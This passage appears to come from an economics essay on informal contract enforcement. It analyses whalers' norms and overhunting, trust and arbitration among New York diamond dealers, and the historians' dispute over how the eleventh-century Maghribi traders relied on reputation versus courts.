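| 1852 | Hillman | 2,000 | 1,314 |
| 1856 | Canton Packet | 1,000 | 813 |
| 1858 | Washington | 600 | 589 |
| 1863 | Richmond | 160 | 491 |
| 1867 | Hercules | 290 | 665 |

The Hillman and the Canton Packet had good seasons, and American whale oil production had peaked only in 1851, so neither poor catches nor a dying industry explains their disputes very well. Both cases did involve anchored whales. The last three disputes came after catches had begun to fail. The whale that the Washington lost yielded 175 barrels, more than a quarter of what the ship caught all season. By 1863 petroleum was also replacing whale oil in lamps, so Ellickson's conjecture is more plausible for the two latest cases. But poor catches would have made captains fight harder for each whale even if they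 expected to go on whaling for decades.

The lawsuits also measure cheating only indirectly, because shipowners at home decided whether to sue. Deal notes that British whalers had a series of lawsuits too, from about 1780 into the early 1800s. British whaling was then overtaking its Dutch rivals off Greenland, so lawsuits could multiply even when the trade was not in decline. Overall, the Okhotsk cases are weak evidence that the last-round problem broke the whalers' system.

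### Overhunting and harm to outsiders

Long before the lawsuits, the whalers' rules were also failing to protect the whales. They settled who owned a whale but did not limit how many whales ships killed. The Sea of Okhotsk held perhaps 3,000 to 6,500 bowheads when commercial whaling began in the 1840s. The average bowhead caught there yielded 120 barrels of oil in 1847 and 1848 but only 68 between 1853 and 1861, a sign that crews were taking younger and smaller animals. By 1871 the whalers had left. Recent estimates put the population at 200 or fewer.

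In *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, Deal reports an objection by the legal scholar R. Brent Walton, who argued in 1999 that whalers destroyed their own industry for short-term gain. If so, it is hard to see how their norms maximised their wealth. Ellickson had already argued that a sensible quota would have required knowledge of how whales breed and a way to monitor catches around the world. Gossip among captains could provide neither, and he thought a formal trade association or a legal system would have done better.

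Whalers may also have seen no need for a quota. Deal finds that before about 1850 most of them thought whales were inexhaustible. In 1834 one retired captain guessed that over a thousand whales died naturally for every one people killed. By the time whalers accepted that stocks were falling, coal oil and then petroleum were taking over their market, and they had little commercial reason to save whales.

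Ellickson adds that killing whales quickly may have been rational for New Englanders even if they knew the damage they were doing. They might have feared that ships from Japan or the southern United States, which they could not control, would take any whales they spared. Suppose New Englanders could kill 10 whales now, or leave them to breed so that ships could catch 15 later. If outsiders would catch half of the 15, New Englanders would get 10 whales by killing now and only 7.5 by waiting. Killing now would leave them 2.5 whales better off and the outsiders 7.5 worse off.

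There is little direct evidence that this fear affected the hunt. Charles Morgan, a New Bedford whaling agent, did warn in 1830 about competition from other American ports, but he worried that they would flood the market with oil and lower prices.

Ellickson argues more generally that norms that make a group's members richer can harm outsiders more than they benefit the members. This lesson does not depend on what New Englanders feared. The whalers' penalties, such as spreading gossip about a captain in New Bedford or refusing to help him out of the ice, worked only among whalers. People who might have hunted the same whales decades later could not use them.

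## Diamond merchants in New York

Diamond dealers in New York have long handed each other parcels of diamonds on credit, sealing the deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing". A dealer who wanted to cheat could leave the country with a rival's stones and sell them almost anywhere, while a whaling captain who kept a rival's whale still had to bring the oil home, where other whalers would hear about it. Yet *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) found that the dealers rarely broke these agreements and settled nearly all their disputes without the courts.

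### Why dealers trade on credit

When Bernstein wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80–85% of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds. It sold them in London ten times a year to 150 to 200 chosen dealers, who each had to pay for a box of stones within a week. Sorting, cutting, polishing and selling the contents took three or four months. Dealers further down the chain also had to buy stones long before they could sell them, because cutters needed work all year and 30–40% of polished-stone sales fell in November and December.

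Most dealers run small businesses with little spare cash, so sellers let them take stones and pay 30 or 60 days later. A seller who has dealt with a buyer for years knows more about that buyer's reliability than a bank does, and can lend on better terms.

Brokers and cutters hold diamonds that they never own. Brokers carry stones around looking for the highest offer, and cutters polish them for a fee. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman, 2006) reports that brokers' commissions can be as low as 1–2% of the sale. It also describes cutters with piles of clients' diamonds in front of them, wrapped in paper inside envelopes labeled with the owners' names. The owners leave without any record that the cutter has their stones.

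Courts were little use against someone who fled with the diamonds, or against the many brokers who could not pay for stones they had lost. A lawsuit in New York might take three years even against a buyer who stayed and could pay. Judges were also reluctant to compensate a seller for the deals he missed while waiting, because nobody could say what those deals would have earned. Bernstein thinks these drawbacks and the trade's liking for secrecy made private agreements more attractive than legally enforceable ones.

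Richman argues in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that dealers had less choice than this suggests, because courts could not enforce credit sales of diamonds at all. Richman's explanation would fit very few trades, while Bernstein's could fit many, and she later extended it to cotton.

### The Diamond Dealers Club

The New York Diamond Dealers Club, founded in 1931, runs a secure trading hall in Manhattan's diamond district. It had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it. Candidates needed two years in the trade and had to answer the board's questions. The club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. New members then spent two years on probation, during which the board could remove them for any reason. Many of the largest dealers traded in private offices but joined anyway. About 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States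 passed through members' hands, and outsiders found it harder to get a steady supply.

Members sign an agreement to take all diamond disputes with each other to arbitrators they elect. Unless the arbitrators decline the case, a member who goes to court instead risks a fine or expulsion. The court will refuse to hear the case anyway, because the agreement is legally binding.

Members filed about 150 disputes a year. The club required them to try to settle first, and only 30 to 40 cases went to judgment. Arbitrators had to rule within ten days of the hearing and gave no written reasons. They could award any damages they thought right and add a fine, often paid as a gift to charity. Many dealers settled because they could not predict what the arbitrators would do.

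The club keeps a dispute secret as long as the loser pays promptly. If he hasn't paid after ten working days, the club posts the decision and his photograph on its premises and informs the other exchanges in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which had twenty members at the time. A dealer who refuses to pay one debt therefore risks his credit in every major diamond market. The judge in the model of the Champagne fairs used the same threat, but the club adds a reward, since a dealer who loses a case and pays can keep his good name.

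The club can also suspend or expel a member who does not pay. Bernstein found that the club preferred suspension, because an expelled member has little left to lose and may sue. Ordinary bankruptcy law can cancel part of a debt, but a bankrupt member who wants to return to the trading hall must still arrange to repay everything he owes to others in the trade.

New York's diamond merchants still rely partly on courts. The Independent Institute's review of Richman's later book *Stateless Commerce* therefore overstates their independence when it calls the diamond market an approximation of a world in which exchange depends on neither law nor its shadow. The club keeps control over disputes partly because judges turn away members who try to sue, and a winner can ask a court to enforce an award. Bernstein found that winners rarely needed to. A court case would have made the default public, and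 the loser would have owed an extra 15% for the winner's legal costs.

She also doubted that arbitration kept most dealers honest. They told her that they offered the same terms to non-members, who had not signed the agreement to arbitrate, and non-members rarely sued each other either. She concluded that dealers were honest mainly because they feared for their reputations. This evidence depends on dealers describing their own behaviour accurately, and non-members who hoped to join had a special reason to behave well. Arbitration also seemed to matter to some dealers, several of whom left a new club in Los Angeles in the early 1980s partly because it had no arbitration.

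### What a reputation system needs

Richman argues that reputation can keep traders in a large market honest only if information about past conduct is accurate and widely available and everyone joins in punishing a cheat. These requirements correspond to a high *p* and a high *s* in the inequality.

The information spreads in the trading hall, where dealers go partly to ask about each other. A wall there shows who is visiting and which members vouch for them, who is a candidate for membership, and who has not paid their debts.

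Accuracy is harder, and Richman thinks arbitration matters most here. He calls the club's role "purely informational", because its arbitrators cannot make a dealer pay if he is willing to leave the trade. But they know the business well enough to tell a broken promise from an honest misunderstanding, so dealers can trust what a posted photograph means. The arbitrators also punish false accusations. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. He apologised, but the story had already spread. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

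Jewish law reinforces this. It forbids spreading damaging falsehoods, or damaging truths without good reason, but requires people to warn anyone who would benefit substantially from knowing. Such safeguards reduce the mistaken punishments that undermine cooperation in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model.

A boycott also has to hold when a cheat offers a better price to anyone who will break it. Richman argues that dealers refuse because being seen with a cheat damages their own reputations, and because a cheat who has already lost most of his business has less reason to be honest with those who still trade with him. The exclusion need not be permanent, as an elder with a strong reputation sometimes agrees to a deal with a disgraced merchant to help him recover.

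### Why theft should still pay

Richman's main objection is that theft can pay even when this system works perfectly. Suppose a broker earns 1% on parcels worth $1 million each, or $10,000 a deal, and has an annual discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that everyone hears of any theft and nobody deals with a thief again, so *p* and *s* both equal 1. Stealing one parcel gains the broker $990,000, the value of the stones less the lost commission. At this discount factor, all future income is worth nine times a year's income, so the broker stays honest only if commissions total at least $110,000 a year, which takes 11 deals.

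Now suppose a client hands the same broker a $10 million parcel. Stealing it would gain the broker $9.9 million and still cost only $990,000 in future income. Better gossip would not deter the theft, because the example already assumes perfect detection and exclusion. Honesty would pay only if the broker handled 110 ordinary parcels a year or had a discount factor of about 0.99.

These figures are invented, and a real thief would probably have to sell below market price. But even at half price, the large parcel would bring about five times what the broker stood to lose. A broker a year from retirement would have only $99,000 at stake, and would gain by stealing even an ordinary parcel.

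Bernstein also saw that a dealer might cheat if one deal was worth more than his reputation. She thought this unlikely in practice because sellers usually take the largest stones to public auction, partly to avoid this risk. Auctions keep some of the most tempting stones out of private deals, but they don't reduce a broker's temptation to cheat when he holds a bag of smaller stones that together may be worth many years of commissions.

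### Family firms

Richman's solution is that dealers and brokers both have more to lose than their own future business, though not the same things. Most dealers and jewellery manufacturers belong to family firms. An older relative introduces a younger one to the trade and promises to cover any losses others suffer by dealing with the newcomer. The younger relative benefits from the family's good name and expects to inherit the business.

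A dealer about to retire therefore still has a reason to be honest, because a theft would ruin relatives who depend on the same reputation. He may have more to lose than before, since several relatives can inherit that reputation. Suppose a dealer has three children in the trade, each expecting to earn $110,000 a year, and he values their income as much as his own. By the arithmetic above, a theft on his last day would cost him just under $3 million.

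That solves the last-round problem, but it would not protect the $10 million parcel. It also works only if other dealers blame the whole family for what one member does. Richman says they do judge dealers partly by their families. The club's rules are consistent with this, since they make it easier for members' children and in-laws to join.

### Standing in a religious community

Family firms do not explain why brokers and cutters are honest. Most of them are ultra-Orthodox Jews, who live in insular and strictly observant communities, and few are building a business to pass on. Many hope to stop working as soon as they can afford to study religious texts full time, and they want the same for their sons. Richman calls them "diamond-studded paupers" because they handle fortunes but own very little.

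They would lose their place in the community if they stole. Its leaders can withhold honours at prayer, access to sought-after teachers or places at selective schools. A family's standing also affects whom the children can marry, since many of these communities arrange marriages. The penalties vary in severity, so leaders can match them to the offence. The club's arbitrators can also bring a case before a rabbinical court, which in extreme cases can exclude a person from the community. Most men study for several years after marrying, so by the time they handle diamonds they usually have a wife and children who tie them to the community.

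Richman explains their honesty with an economic model of clubs. A person's well-being depends on ordinary goods, religious goods available only inside the community, and the average religious participation of other members. The model assumes that well-being is zero if any of these is zero. A thief who flees with $10 million can buy many ordinary goods but loses all the religious ones, so his well-being falls to zero. Members also benefit from each other's participation, so they all have a reason to keep each other in line.

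In the model, no parcel is large enough to make up for exile, so theft is irrational by assumption. But Richman acknowledges that some members leave for other sects or less observant communities, and that thefts do happen. A more plausible assumption is that these brokers would lose much more than their commissions if exiled. In the example, the broker would have to value life in the community at about $8.9 million for honesty to be the better choice.

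### Diamond networks in other countries

If Richman is right, other diamond centres should also depend on family or community ties. In India, Jains from the town of Palanpur run the largest diamond companies, usually as family businesses. Couriers called Angadias, who come only from the Patel community in one district of Gujarat, take diamonds by train from Mumbai to the cutting factories. Richman reports that a typical group of thirty, unarmed and plainly dressed, carried $4 million in diamonds a day, and that each courier earned less than $50 a month. Each carried about $133,000 of diamonds on average, worth more than 200 years' pay. *Precious Resolution* (2017) uses interviews to describe how Jain merchants, like those in New York, use arbitration within their own community.

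Israel is a partial exception. In the industry's early years, refugees without family connections learned to cut diamonds in small workshops and then opened their own. Richman suggests that they were unlikely to flee, would have found it hard to hide in such a small country, and may have felt a strong national bond after the Holocaust. The explanation is plausible, but he offers it after the fact for a case that did not fit. Israel's exchange later admitted only relatives of existing members.

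Indian cutting factories, by contrast, can hire people from outside these networks because managers supervise them on site. Supervision can therefore replace some trust, although a broker who travels around the city looking for buyers is much harder to supervise than a cutter at a bench.

Richman calls his survey of these centres cursory and says it gives his theory preliminary support. He mostly describes networks that succeeded. A stronger test would also include any close-knit communities that tried to trade diamonds on credit and failed.

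### Insiders and outsiders

The ties that make dealers trustworthy to each other also make it hard for newcomers to compete with them. Dealers are suspicious of anyone without relatives in the trade, however honest, and Richman notes that the industry loses new ideas as a result. Summarising Richman's book in *Commerce Without Law*, Gulati and Weidemaier add that insiders can capture such a system for their own ends.

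The club's treatment of the dealer Martin Rapaport shows how this can happen. Rapaport published a weekly list of diamond prices, which helped retailers bargain. In the early 1980s the club expelled him. The stated reason was that he had told the press that diamond dealers would sell to the devil, but Bernstein says the real reason was the price list. The club also sued him for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing the list.

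The campaign failed. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the publicity led the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, to investigate whether the club was restricting trade. The commission later dropped the investigation, and the club settled with Rapaport and readmitted him. By 1992 he was one of its arbitrators. Bernstein argues that the club could not drive him out of the industry because he had not cheated anyone. Dealers shun a person who does not pay because dealing with him is risky, but they had no such reason to avoid a man who published prices.

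The dispute also weakened the club's power over people who did cheat. Fearing more lawsuits and another investigation, the club began waiting for a court to confirm the arbitrators' decision before expelling a member. Lawyers became common at hearings, and arbitrators grew more reluctant to depart from New York law. The club could still use its main threat, which was to post a defaulter's photograph.

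The system protected some outsiders better than others. Richman says that diamond communities punish members who cheat outside customers, because a reputation for honesty brings business to everyone. People harmed by the trade in "conflict diamonds" had no such protection, because they were not customers who could take their business elsewhere. Armed groups in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone sold these stones to pay for wars. Buyers could not tell them from other diamonds by inspection, and both kinds reached Antwerp through similarly long chains of sellers. De Beers estimated that conflict diamonds made up 4% of the world market, but the American and British governments suspected that the share was much higher.

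### How trust declined

In 2006, Richman called the ultra-Orthodox community's enforcement "remarkably effective". *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) reported that trust among merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. It makes sense that both declined, because a ruling has little force if dealers no longer expect each other to shun someone who ignores it.

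The system had been under growing strain for decades. In the late 1970s, an American laboratory began issuing certificates that graded polished stones. These certificates and published price lists let people with little expertise enter the trade, and profits fell. A crash in the early 1980s made banks less willing to lend to small dealers, and dealers often argued over how long buyers had to pay. By the time of Bernstein's study, younger dealers who knew their partners less well were writing down terms that older dealers had settled with a handshake.

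Indian merchants entered the world market on a large scale at about the same time. Their share of the New York club's members rose from 2% in the late 1980s to between 10% and 15% by 2006. Their success shows that family and community ties still worked within a network. But a rabbinical court has no authority over a Jain dealer, and an ultra-Orthodox broker may care little about a Jain family's opinion. Richman notes that the two communities had long traded with outsiders, so diversity alone cannot explain the decline. Still, as the market became more diverse, more deals depended on reputation without the religious penalties that he thinks brokers need.

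Honest brokers and cutters could also expect less future business. In the two decades to 2006, Antwerp lost nearly 90% of its cutting jobs and Israel about 70%, mostly to cheaper factories in Asia. De Beers was promoting branded diamonds that customers could buy without having a broker search for them, and by one estimate websites already accounted for 15% of American diamond sales. Richman predicted that these changes might end the role of the ultra-Orthodox in the trade.

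If these changes lead the broker in the example to expect a 15% chance each year of being put out of business, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.765, and future income is worth only about 3.3 times a year's commissions instead of nine. Stealing any parcel worth more than about $360,000 would then be profitable. Neither Bernstein nor Richman's earlier work counts thefts or unpaid debts over time, so it is unclear whether brokers responded this way.

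Dealers' memories are weaker evidence. In Rapaport's *Profile*, published by the company that grew out of the disputed price list, one dealer recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s a spoken *mazal* was stronger than a written contract, while "today a word is not as strong". But an elderly Israeli dealer had already made a similar complaint to Bernstein in 1989, saying that dealers had once been honest because it was the only decent way to behave, and were now honest because it was good for business.

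The evidence of trouble with arbitration is firmer. In 2017 Israel's exchange put a retired judge in charge of disputes worth $400,000 or more. National Jeweler's *Retired Judge Now to Settle Disputes at Diamond Exchange* (2017) called this a break with 80 years of tradition. The head of the Israel Diamond Institute told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that he hoped a neutral judge would renew people's confidence. The exchange gave up some of the expertise that Richman valued in arbitrators to get someone with no friends or rivals in the trade.

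New York's system may have partly recovered. Ben Kinzler, a lawyer who has handled many arbitration cases, told JCK that the club had done a great job of restoring its arbitrators' credibility, which implies that they had lost some. In Rapaport News' *New York Adapting to Changing Diamond Market*, a representative of the club called arbitration the most important service it offers members. Most of the dealers Bernstein interviewed had said that having arbitration available made little difference to them. If members now value it more, one reason may be that they trust each other less.

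Some diamond companies also rely openly on the courts. The law firm Steptoe reports that it persuaded a federal judge in New York to confirm an arbitration award to a company owned by the diamond magnate Lev Leviev against a former business partner. The award was reportedly more than $100 million. The judge sealed the opinion, but several newspapers and trade publications covered the case.

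## The Maghribi traders and the dispute over the evidence

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants whose families had settled in the Maghreb, the Muslim lands west of Egypt. In the eleventh century they traded flax, pepper, olive oil and textiles, mainly between Egypt, Tunisia and Sicily. They routinely entrusted goods to agents who were much harder to check on than a New York diamond broker across the street from the stones' owner. A merchant in Egypt who sent flax to an agent in Sicily was 13 to 50 days' journey from his goods. Economists often cite the traders as evidence that long-distance trade can flourish without courts, but historians dispute both how the traders kept each other honest and how much they relied on the law.

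Agents had many ways to cheat. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, give the example of an agent in Palermo who sells goods for a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo), reports a lower price than he received and keeps the difference. An agent could also neglect the goods or vanish with them. Storms, pirates and sudden price changes made it hard to tell dishonesty from bad luck. Still, using agents let a merchant trade in several ports at once without having to travel with his goods.

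Most agents worked for favours rather than pay. About three quarters of these arrangements were "formal friendships" (*suhba* in Arabic), in which two traders did jobs for each other and neither could sue over bad work. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, explains that the favours had to be of equal value but could differ in kind. A great merchant might write a short letter of introduction to repay a lesser one for two weeks of gathering flax.

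Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Jews left old papers there instead of throwing them away, in case they contained the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents.

### Greif's model of wages and boycotts

Greif asks how much a merchant must pay an agent to keep him honest. In his model, every agent will cheat if he would earn more by cheating, and a merchant dismisses any agent who cheats him. An honest agent can also lose his job, for instance if the merchant goes bankrupt or moves his trade to another port. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

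Suppose an agent holds goods worth 100 dinars, has a discount factor of 0.9 and can earn nothing in other work. Suppose also that an honest agent who loses one job finds another at once. Steady work at a wage of W per round is then worth 10W, which is W now plus 9W for all later rounds.

Suppose first that only the cheated merchant punishes the agent. He dismisses the agent, who spends one round idle and then finds a new employer. By cheating, the agent gains 100 dinars but loses his wage, W, for this round and the next, together worth 1.9W. To keep him honest, the merchant has to pay a wage of about 53 dinars, more than half the value of the goods. Few merchants could afford to use agents at that wage.

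Now suppose nobody will hire a known cheat. An agent who cheats gives up all 10W, so a wage of 10 dinars is enough. This is the same inequality as before, with the wage as the benefit of each honest round.

The boycott helps every merchant by making honest agents cheaper, but that does not explain why any one merchant would join it. The cheat may be the best-placed agent in Palermo, and the merchant has lost nothing to him. Greif argues that a merchant would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. Suppose each job has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round through no fault of the agent. An agent with a clean record then finds another employer, but a known cheat cannot, so a job is worth only about 3.6W to him. A merchant would have to pay him 28 dinars to keep him honest, when he could hire someone else for 10.

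Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to join the boycott, so nobody needs to punish a merchant who breaks it. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, merchants join because they fear being punished themselves. In Greif's argument, an agent who has cheated once has less to lose than other agents, but he need not be a worse person.

But the boycott depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect others to hire the cheat, he has as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent, so they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected a boycott and the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa did not, which led Genoa to rely more on courts. He attributes the difference to culture.

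Greif also describes a rule that made cheating riskier for agents who traded on their own account. If a known cheat sent his own goods abroad, his agents could steal from him without damaging their reputations. Greif finds that 71% of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sample worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa.

The wage fits the history less well than any other part of the model, because formal friends received none. Greif suggested to Bernstein that a merchant might have provided the premium by doing his own favours especially well. She objects that this would have increased what the agent owed him in return. Harbord (2006) models formal friendships directly in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, to bring the theory closer to the letters. Greif's reasoning may also work without a wage. A merchant who cannot offer a known cheat better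 terms than he offers others has even more reason to avoid him.

### Accused agents

In about 1055, a rumour spread that Abun ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled the money of a Maghribi elder. Abun wrote to Hayyim ben Ammar, a leading Sicilian merchant and former partner, complaining that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters. He wrote that when he greeted people, they answered that he owed money, and the rumoured sum grew from a hundred gold coins to a thousand. He suspected that Nahray ben Nissim, the most prominent merchant in Fustat, was not replying because he feared what others would think. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the region would become his partner.

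In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif treats this as clear evidence that traders punished people who had not cheated them personally. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Abun's accuser had heard the charge in a court, so gossip merely supplemented the law. Greif answers that the word in the original is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. That correction seems fair. But in a footnote, Greif identifies the elder as Hayyim's father. This weakens his case, because Hayyim would have had a personal grievance. Nahray's silence is therefore better evidence of group punishment, though it relies on Abun's guess about Nahray's motives.

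The punishment was not total or permanent. Bernstein points out that four years later Abun wrote to Nahray and enclosed a letter for him to forward to Hayyim. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abun cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his business network. If so, a man whom others came to see as innocent still lost many future dealings because of the rumour.

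Ibn Awkal was the leading merchant in Fustat a generation before Nahray. He thought that Samhun ben Da'ud, a trader in Tunisia, had wronged him, and he withheld money owed to Samhun's creditors. Samhun protested that letters condemning him had "reached everyone" and that his reputation was being ruined. He also pointed out that he had taken a loss on some silk and had paid one of Ibn Awkal's debts with his own money.

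Fear of a bad reputation may have affected traders even before anyone accused them. Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold a partner's pepper for a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with his partner, though he had no legal duty to. Because Khalluf planned to do less business with this partner, Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end the partnership smoothly, and the letter describing the sales is consistent with either motive.

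In the journal version of their article (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They are right that no letter records an agreement among the traders never to hire a cheat. Bernstein, who worked from about 200 letters available in English, also found no case of traders completely excluding someone.

Greif told her that his theory does not need a complete boycott, and the arithmetic supports him. If a bad reputation keeps the agent in the example out of work for five rounds instead of one, the wage needed to keep him honest falls from 53 dinars to about 21. A complete boycott would lower it to 10, so the partial one achieves nearly three quarters of the saving. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, because a partial boycott looks much like merchants separately deciding to be careful.

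### How the traders used courts

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the traders had working courts and used them. Jewish courts heard most of their civil cases, and traders sometimes registered a transaction with both a Jewish court and a Muslim judge. Jewish officials could hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make him pay. Traders with a formal friendship often also had a partnership, with written terms on investments, profits and when to settle accounts.

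Their conclusion has changed. Greif's web page on the debate quotes their 2008 paper, which called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts. By 2009 they placed it alongside reputation and repeated dealing. In 2012 they argued that the evidence was too poor to show how important the courts were, and that traders used them as a last resort. Greif is not a neutral source, but his quotations show that they weakened their claim. They also accepted in the 2012 article that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements informally.

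Greif says he never denied that Maghribis went to court, but he argues that courts could do little about an agent overseas. The Jewish court struggled to find people who had emigrated and could not check an agent's report. It also awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. In a dispute from 1085, a merchant in Alexandria had been waiting about ten years for money from a partner who kept avoiding him. He pursued the case in Fustat after hearing that his partner was there. Greif complains that Edwards and Ogilvie cite this dispute 13 times in the footnotes to their argument about courts without making clear that it is the same case.

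A dispute from about 1040 shows how closely lawsuits and gossip could work together. Ya'qub ibn Allan, in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yahya of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and appealed to the Jewish court several times without getting his money. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. A document authorising someone to act against Yahya arrived in Tunisia, and the recipient showed it to everyone. People turned hostile and withheld money they owed Yahya. Edwards and Ogilvie interpret this as a legal case, while Greif interprets it as a boycott. The document seems to have hurt Yahya mainly by making the accusation public and believable, much as a posted photograph does at the Diamond Dealers Club.

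Greif finds only four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents among the court cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. He argues that the agents in these cases cheated when it was especially profitable. In one case, a trader named Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with valuable goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran off leaving a large debt. Officials suspected the brother of helping the alchemist escape and seized the goods, but the brother bribed them to return the goods. Abraham then had to ask the Jewish court to help him recover the goods from his brother. Greif suggests that the brother now saw his future in alchemy, so a bad name among merchants meant little to him. This would be an example of the last-round problem, but four cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

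The traders also followed many legal formalities. They did business in front of witnesses, used notaries and preferred written partnerships, which some historians take as evidence that they meant to rely on the law. Bernstein argues that these habits would have been just as useful for protecting a reputation. A written agreement made clear what counted as cheating, and a witness could write to the owner of the goods to confirm an agent's story. About a third of written partnership agreements for long-distance trade even waived the right to challenge a partner in court.

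She adds that traders usually left the year off their letters, although courts required it, which suggests they did not intend to use the letters as evidence. This point is weaker, because people writing to a colleague about this month's prices rarely have reason to give the year.

The state also affected the trade outside the courts. Local officials sometimes made merchants cover a bankrupt colleague's debts to foreigners, which gave the merchants a reason to watch each other. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* reports that a later ruler of Egypt barred non-Muslims from the country's trade with the Far East, after which the Maghribi traders merged into the wider Jewish community. On that account, their system ended because of a government decree rather than a loss of trust.

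### What survived in the storeroom

*Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif's 2008 reply to his critics, reports that less than 1% of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind. Much of that activity had nothing to do with trade. Bernstein reports slightly higher figures from Goldberg, who found that traders mentioned legal action in 5% of their letters, though it made up only 1.4% of the text.

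These counts cannot show that courts were unimportant, because an effective court might deter cheating so well that few people need to sue. Greif himself warns against judging an institution by how often people use it. Edwards and Ogilvie raise the same difficulty about the coalition, since Greif can explain the small number of boycotts by saying that the threat of one was enough to deter cheating. Rare punishment could therefore mean either that the deterrent was strong or that there was none.

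The records may also be unrepresentative. Muslim courts worked in Arabic script, and the rule about preserving God's name applied to papers in Hebrew letters. Edwards and Ogilvie therefore suspect that many lawsuits left no trace in the Geniza. Greif replies that the Geniza contains many documents in Arabic script, probably because people did not sort their papers before depositing them there. In one published collection of 159 Arabic legal documents, he counts at least 16 that show economic ties between people of different faiths. Only one of those concerns long-distance trade, and it is a Jewish trader's complaint that a judge had confiscated his goods.

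Comparing documents from the same archive avoids part of this problem. Greif examined 105 partnership documents, from Maghribis and others, that another scholar had published. Of about 35 concerning long-distance trade, at most three involved a trade dispute, and none was clearly a dispute with an agent. Of the other 70, which concerned local commerce and industry, 22 involved a dispute. The same community therefore seems to have litigated much more often over local business than overseas trade.

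Court records of disputes with overseas agents may also be scarce because merchants had to sue where the agent was. The records of a case in Palermo would not have ended up in a storeroom in Fustat. But the merchant would probably have written to his friends about it, and the letters seldom mention such suits. On balance, the evidence favours Greif's view that courts played a small part in these disputes, though we can infer less from it about how far the possibility of a lawsuit kept agents honest.

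Bernstein identifies a bias that could make gossip look more effective than it was. About 85% of the letters went to Ibn Awkal, Nahray and the Fustat traders they dealt with directly, who were the merchants an agent would have been most afraid to cheat. Historians know much less about how a small trader in Palermo treated a small trader in Tunisia. On the other hand, few letters sent from Fustat survive, so if a merchant there denounced an agent to traders in other ports, the letter would usually be missing.

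### A network instead of a coalition

The opposing sides now agree that a trader's reputation mattered to people other than the one he had cheated, but they disagree about whether the whole group shunned cheats and how much the law mattered. Historians also disagree about how much reputation mattered. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), Goldberg wrote that Edwards and Ogilvie could not dismiss the evidence for reputation so easily. Yet in 2012 she called reputation a minor addition to markets and legal institutions, and wrote that there was no evidence that the merchants had ever excluded an established trader or had the power to do so.

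Bernstein tries to explain how reputation could have worked without a coalition. She argues that the traders probably formed a "small-world network", in which people in each town know each other well and a few of them have links to other towns. News can cross the whole network through only a few people. A trader in Tunisia who wanted to know about someone in Fustat could ask the Tahertis, a powerful local merchant family, and they could ask Nahray. Traders did not need to hear about every dishonest agent, as long as they could ask about an agent before hiring him.

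The traders in each town met at synagogue, in the market and at auctions. Each main port also had a "Merchants' Representative", an established trader who stored goods, received mail and helped to settle disputes. Because he handled the mail, he could see who had stopped writing to whom. His business depended on foreign merchants trusting his port, so he had a reason to pass on accurate information.

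In this account each trader could avoid people he had heard bad things about, so the traders never had to agree on a boycott or decide who belonged to the group. Losing even a few partners could do a trader serious harm, because traders had to meet in person to begin a formal friendship. A typical merchant dealt with about fifty others and had met many of them on his travels as an apprentice. Replacing them in middle age would have taken years, and potential partners would have asked for references.

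One of Goldberg's findings fits this explanation. Where the postal routes did not reach, more than half of the transactions that traders described led to a complaint about an agent or a report of a loss. Merchants there could not easily check an agent's story against other people's letters. This suggests that information helped keep agents honest, although remote places may also have been riskier for other reasons.

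Bernstein acknowledges that the surviving letters cannot prove that the network had this shape, because too many of the connections are missing. Her account also does not rule out Greif's, because news could have travelled through a network while merchants avoided known cheats for the reason he gives. But it does show that people can enforce standards across a much larger area than Shasta County or Manhattan's diamond district without all knowing each other, as long as some of them connect the local groups.

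It also shows why the system protected some traders much better than others. In all five of Greif's main cases, the person who imposed or could have imposed the penalty was a large or well-connected merchant. Traders had a word, *jah*, for the standing and connections that gave such people influence. A small agent might lose access to several ports for cheating Ibn Awkal, who had little to fear from such an agent's complaints.

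Merchants of similar standing could also have too much to lose by punishing each other. Ibn Awkal once sent the Tahertis silver to forward to Spain. The Tahertis melted it down for their own use, and the two families went on doing business with each other for at least another four years.

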